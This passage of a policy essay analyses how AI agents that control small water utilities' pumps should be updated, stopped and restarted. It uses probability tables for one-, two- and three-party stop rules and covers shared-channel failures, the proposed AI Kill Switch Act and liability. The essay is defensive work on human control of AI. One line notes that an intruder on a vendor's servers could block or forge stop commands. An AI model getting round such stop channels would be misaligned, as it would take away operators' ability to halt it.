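Suppose a small waterworks has no test system and would notice only 5 per cent of bad updates before installing them. Its checks would prevent $10,000 of expected loss, so the break-even point is under ten hours. A small utility also has less to lose, but the break-even point stays the same if B and E shrink in the same proportion. The right to delay an update is therefore worth little to a utility that can't use the delay to learn anything.

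Small utilities can have somebody else test their updates. CSET's workshop report recommends more mutual assistance between operators, including informal efforts to vet products together. If 50 small utilities shared a laboratory that caught 80 per cent of bad updates, each would get the same 6.4 days as a large utility. The laboratory would still miss faults that depend on one town's unusual valves, so each utility should keep the final decision on updates.

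Someone has to pay for this. The OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, which draws on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants, makes 18 recommendations to Congress and the administration. They include better funding for operators with few resources and protection for old equipment that nobody can patch, according to The IT Nerd (2026), in *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*. Larry Clinton, president of the Internet Security Alliance, an industry group, thinks these operators are willing but lack capital, and he suggests grants, tax incentives and cost-sharing.

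The Institute for Security and Technology's *Fragile Foundations Sprint* advises operators that can't afford good security to disconnect whatever they can't protect. It also suggests a "Day Without Internet" drill to practise manual work. In a town of 2,000 people, an agent that runs the pumps may save less in electricity than it costs to supervise, so the town might do better to keep its float switches.

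### Should one party be able to stop the agent, or must several agree?

Suppose the operator, the vendor and the regulator all watch the pump agent. Each misses a needed stop with probability 0.1 and wrongly stops a harmless agent with probability 0.02. If they judge independently, the results depend on how many must agree:

| Rule | Chance of missing a needed stop | Chance of a wrongful stop |
|---|---|---|
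| Any one may stop the agent | 0.001 | 0.059 |
| Two must agree | 0.028 | 0.0012 |
| All three must agree | 0.271 | 0.000008 |

Under the two-party rule, for example, the group misses a needed stop if exactly two or all three parties miss it, which has a probability of 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028.

To choose between the rules, the utility has to know how often alarms occur and how much harm each mistake does. Suppose the agent causes one dangerous situation and 50 harmless alarms a year. If any one party may stop it, the utility can expect about three wrongful stops a year, compared with one about every 17 years if two must agree. Letting any one party stop the agent is worth the extra wrongful stops only if a missed stop does more than about 107 times as much harm as a wrongful one.

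Whether one party should be able to stop the agent alone depends more on the fallback than on the agent's reliability. If good older automation can take over, a wrongful stop might cost $2,000 in electricity and staff time, while failing to make a necessary stop costs $10 million. The second cost is 5,000 times the first, so any one party should be able to stop the agent. If a wrongful stop would leave a town without water and cost $1 million, the ratio is only ten, and two parties should have to agree.

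### What the three parties share

The three parties' mistakes, like thefts of signing keys, may not be independent. The parties may all read the same reservoir sensor, or rely on the model developer's account of what the model can do. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a false reading hides the danger from all three. A rule that lets any one party stop the agent would then fail about 5.1 per cent of the time, compared with 0.1 per cent if their mistakes were independent.

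False readings can also cause unnecessary stops. If a false reading has a 1 per cent chance of making all three parties believe in a danger that doesn't exist, the two-party rule causes a wrongful stop about 1.1 per cent of the time, roughly nine times as often as before. Requiring all three to agree barely helps, because they have all seen the same false reading.

A shared channel causes a similar problem. If all three parties send their stop commands through the vendor's servers, an intruder on those servers might block every command or forge agreement from all three parties. A separate gauge and a switch inside the plant would improve safety more than giving a fourth organisation a vote.

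People may also wait for someone else to act. In February 2026 a man fell on an escalator at a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, and his clothing caught in the steps. According to Perez, riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. Suppose each of the three parties misses half of all needed stops because it expects the others to act. Nobody would then act in 12.5 per cent of cases, which is worse than relying on one party that misses 10 per cent. One party, normally the operator, should have a duty to stop a dangerous agent, while the others should have only a right to stop it.

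### A public emergency stop

Perez surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found binding stop requirements in only seven. He also used two language models to code reports of harm from AI. In about 80 per cent of the 1,213 incidents he kept, nothing stopped the system. This figure probably overstates the problem, because cases where an early stop prevented harm may never enter a database of incidents. His breakdown of what was missing is more useful. Where the harm was physical or the system was an agent, it was usually the technical means to stop the system. For pump agents, the law should therefore require a working off switch before it authorises more officials to order its use.

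Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in Congress in July 2026. As Perez describes it, the bill would require developers above a certain size to be able to stop a model's output, suspend access and shut the system down. After a defined incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to do so. A developer could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force while the secretary decided. The bill's supporters include the Future of Life Institute and ControlAI, two groups that campaign on the dangers of advanced AI.

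Perez objects that the bill lets the authorities act only after an incident, and that it sets no time limit on their orders and no conditions for restarting. He would let them act against serious and imminent harm, and also issue orders to cloud companies and others that host or connect agents. Each order would name the activity to stop, give reasons and expire after a short period unless the authority showed that it was still necessary.

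An order affecting a waterworks also has to deal with what happens to the pumps. The bill would have the secretary consider requiring a switch to a backup system or an earlier version. Perez goes further and would make utilities legally responsible for maintaining a defined minimum service whenever an AI system is interrupted. Perez's approach is better because an official in Washington can't check 200 pumping stations before signing an order.

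Pendleton and colleagues want governments and companies to act now, before AI becomes too costly to change or remove, by applying established practices for introducing new technology into critical systems. Their argument applies especially to fallbacks. A utility can keep its old pump controls fairly cheaply while they still work, but once it has scrapped them and their operators have retired, it would have to buy and learn a new system.

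### Three cases

The calculations lead to different answers for different agents:

| Power | Agent that only advises | Agent that controls pumps | One agent at hundreds of utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve a routine update | Vendor | Operator | Each operator, in stages |
| Approve a new model or wider permissions | Operator | Operator; regulator if the agreed limits change | Regulator once for the product, then each operator |
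| Stop it at one site | Operator or vendor | Operator; others if a fallback is ready | Operator |
| Stop it everywhere | Vendor | Does not arise | Vendor and regulator together |

An advisory agent might check requests to switch off power lines for repair and leave every decision to staff. A bad update might cost $1 million in delays and mistakes, and an attack $2 million. With the other numbers unchanged, testing prevents $1,600 of expected loss and each day of waiting costs $1,000, so testing is worth a delay of up to 1.6 days. Automatic updates from the vendor are reasonable for this agent. Either party should also be able to stop it, since staff can check requests themselves for a while.

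The answer changes if staff approve almost everything the agent recommends without reading it, because the agent then makes the decisions in practice. It also changes if somebody gives the agent permission to send commands. The operator itself should therefore approve any change in permissions, even one the vendor considers routine.

A bad update to the pump agent can empty a reservoir, and under the first set of numbers there are up to 6.4 days for testing. This favours requiring the operator's signature on updates, as one of Uptane's arrangements for vehicle fleets would. Staff should be able to stop the agent without asking anybody. The vendor should also be able to stop it remotely if tests show that the older automation takes over reliably.

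A remote stop should need the operator's agreement if no fallback exists. If the utility can't test an update, a shared laboratory should recommend whether to approve it. Where pipes lose pressure within seconds, only automatic fallback is fast enough.

*Compute-Sovereignty Capture* calls providers "common-mode dependencies", meaning that one failure can affect everyone who relies on them. Suppose a bad update to a shared agent hits all 200 utilities at once, spare crews run out, and each utility loses three times as much as it would alone. The break-even point for testing then rises from 6.4 days to 19.2.

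But attackers can also reach many victims at once. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Attacks on OT* describes a group that used an AI attack tool and tried to sign in to the Microsoft accounts of more than 2,250 organisations, at 2,900 attempts a minute. Those were office systems and cloud services. If an attack on the pump agents could spread as widely, though, E would also triple and the break-even point would return to 6.4 days. A staged rollout is better than making all 200 utilities wait, because at least the first twenty get the fix at once.

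Wrongly stopping the agents at every site would do severe damage. In the SANS survey, only 15 per cent of respondents said their organisations could run plants by hand for more than 48 hours. If the same share held for the 200 utilities, only 30 could do so. A stop at every site should therefore require both the vendor and the regulator to agree, while each operator keeps the power to stop its own agent.

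If regular drills showed that older automation took over safely at nearly every utility, a wrongful stop would do little harm and either party could act alone. Requiring both parties to agree also fails if attackers control the vendor's channel, because they could fake the vendor's agreement. In that case the regulator should warn the utilities by another route, and each utility should use its own switch.

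### Urgent security fixes

A vendor that finds a dangerous flaw can't wait for ordinary approval, so it should be able to mark a fix as urgent if it explains the danger and leaves unrelated functions alone. The utility would then have a short deadline, perhaps one day, to install the fix, cut the agent off from outside networks, or switch the pumps to older automation. It could still refuse the update, but it couldn't leave the agent running with the flaw exposed.

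Disconnecting an agent gives the utility more time to test an update. Suppose attackers are using the flaw and h, the daily chance of attack, has risen tenfold, which leaves about 15 hours for testing. If disconnecting the agent lowers h by 90 per cent, the utility has 6.4 days again. Patrick Miller of Ampyx Cyber reaches a similar conclusion from CISA's alert of 30 November 2026 about AI attack tools. He argues that owners can't patch control systems within three days but can control which ones are reachable from the internet.

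An agent that relies on a hosted model stops working when the utility disconnects it, so older automation has to take over. The regulator shouldn't have to approve an urgent fix in advance, but it should review the vendor's evidence within a week or so. Otherwise some vendors will mark every update as urgent.

### Who decides on a restart?

Restarting an agent calls for more caution than stopping it. Suppose three parties are deciding whether a stopped agent is safe, and each independently overlooks a danger 10 per cent of the time. If all three must agree to the restart, the chance that a dangerous agent is restarted is 0.1 per cent. If any one of them can restart it alone, the chance is 27.1 per cent. So a utility that lets any party stop the agent should normally require every party to agree before restarting it.

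If every party must agree, each has a veto, which a vendor could abuse in a dispute over money. A party that objects should have to give its reasons by a deadline, and someone independent should be able to overrule the objection. A regulator's order should expire unless the regulator renews it. Even when everyone agrees, the operator should choose the timing, because it knows whether staff are available and how full the reservoirs are.

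Anthropic's Fable 5 returned in a fairly similar way. Perez notes that the government validated the company's fix and that access returned in stages, although no law required either step. The pump agent could also return in stages, first with no control, then controlling one station, then the rest.

A poor fallback makes it harder to keep an agent shut down. If a utility can run its pumps by hand for only two days, its managers will be under great pressure to restart the agent on the third, whatever the investigation has found.

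### Who pays for a refused update or a wrongful stop?

If a utility refuses a security fix and attackers then use the flaw to cut off a town's water, the utility's liability should depend on whether the delay was reasonable given what it knew. American courts sometimes judge negligence by a similar test, the Hand formula, which comes from a 1947 case about a barge. It treats a party as negligent if it skipped a precaution that would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent.

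With the first set of numbers, a five-day delay for testing added $125,000 in expected losses and prevented $160,000, so the utility acted reasonably. A 60-day delay added $1.5 million and prevented the same $160,000. After a delay that long, the utility should bear much of the loss, unless it had disconnected the agent or handed over the pumps. The vendor should still pay for damage that occurs before a careful operator could have installed the fix, since the flaw was in its product. If the vendor bundled the fix with new functions that the utility had good reason to avoid, it should pay for longer.

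Clinton proposes a legal safe harbour for AI developers and deployers that adopt recognised security and testing standards. This would encourage small vendors and utilities to follow the standards and let operators make reasonable decisions without fearing ruinous liability. But standards for AI agents are still immature, and a vendor could meet them all while knowing about a fault they don't cover. Neither the safe harbour nor a regulator's approval should protect a party that hid a fault it knew about.

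Liability for wrongful stops needs a similar balance. A vendor that has to pay for every stop that turns out to be unnecessary will hesitate when it sees a real danger, but one that never has to pay can stop agents too readily or use a supposed safety problem to win a commercial dispute. Perez describes a useful model from railways, where anyone may use the emergency controls provided for passengers, though using them without reasonable cause is an offence punishable by a fine. Likewise, a vendor should not have to pay if it had reasonable evidence of danger and gave as much warning as it safely could, but it should pay for all the damage if it switched off the pumps over an unpaid bill.

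Neither the vendor nor the utility chooses a stop that the government orders. Compensation from public funds would spread the cost and give officials a reason to check their evidence. Clinton also suggests cyber insurance with government support for very large losses, partly because so many customers depend on the same few models. An ordinary insurer that can cover one flooded pumping station might not survive 200 claims from the same night.

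The operator should bear part of the loss from a mistaken stop if it failed to maintain its fallback automation. A stop that would have cost $2,000 with that automation working might cost $1 million without it, and the vendor had no control over that difference.
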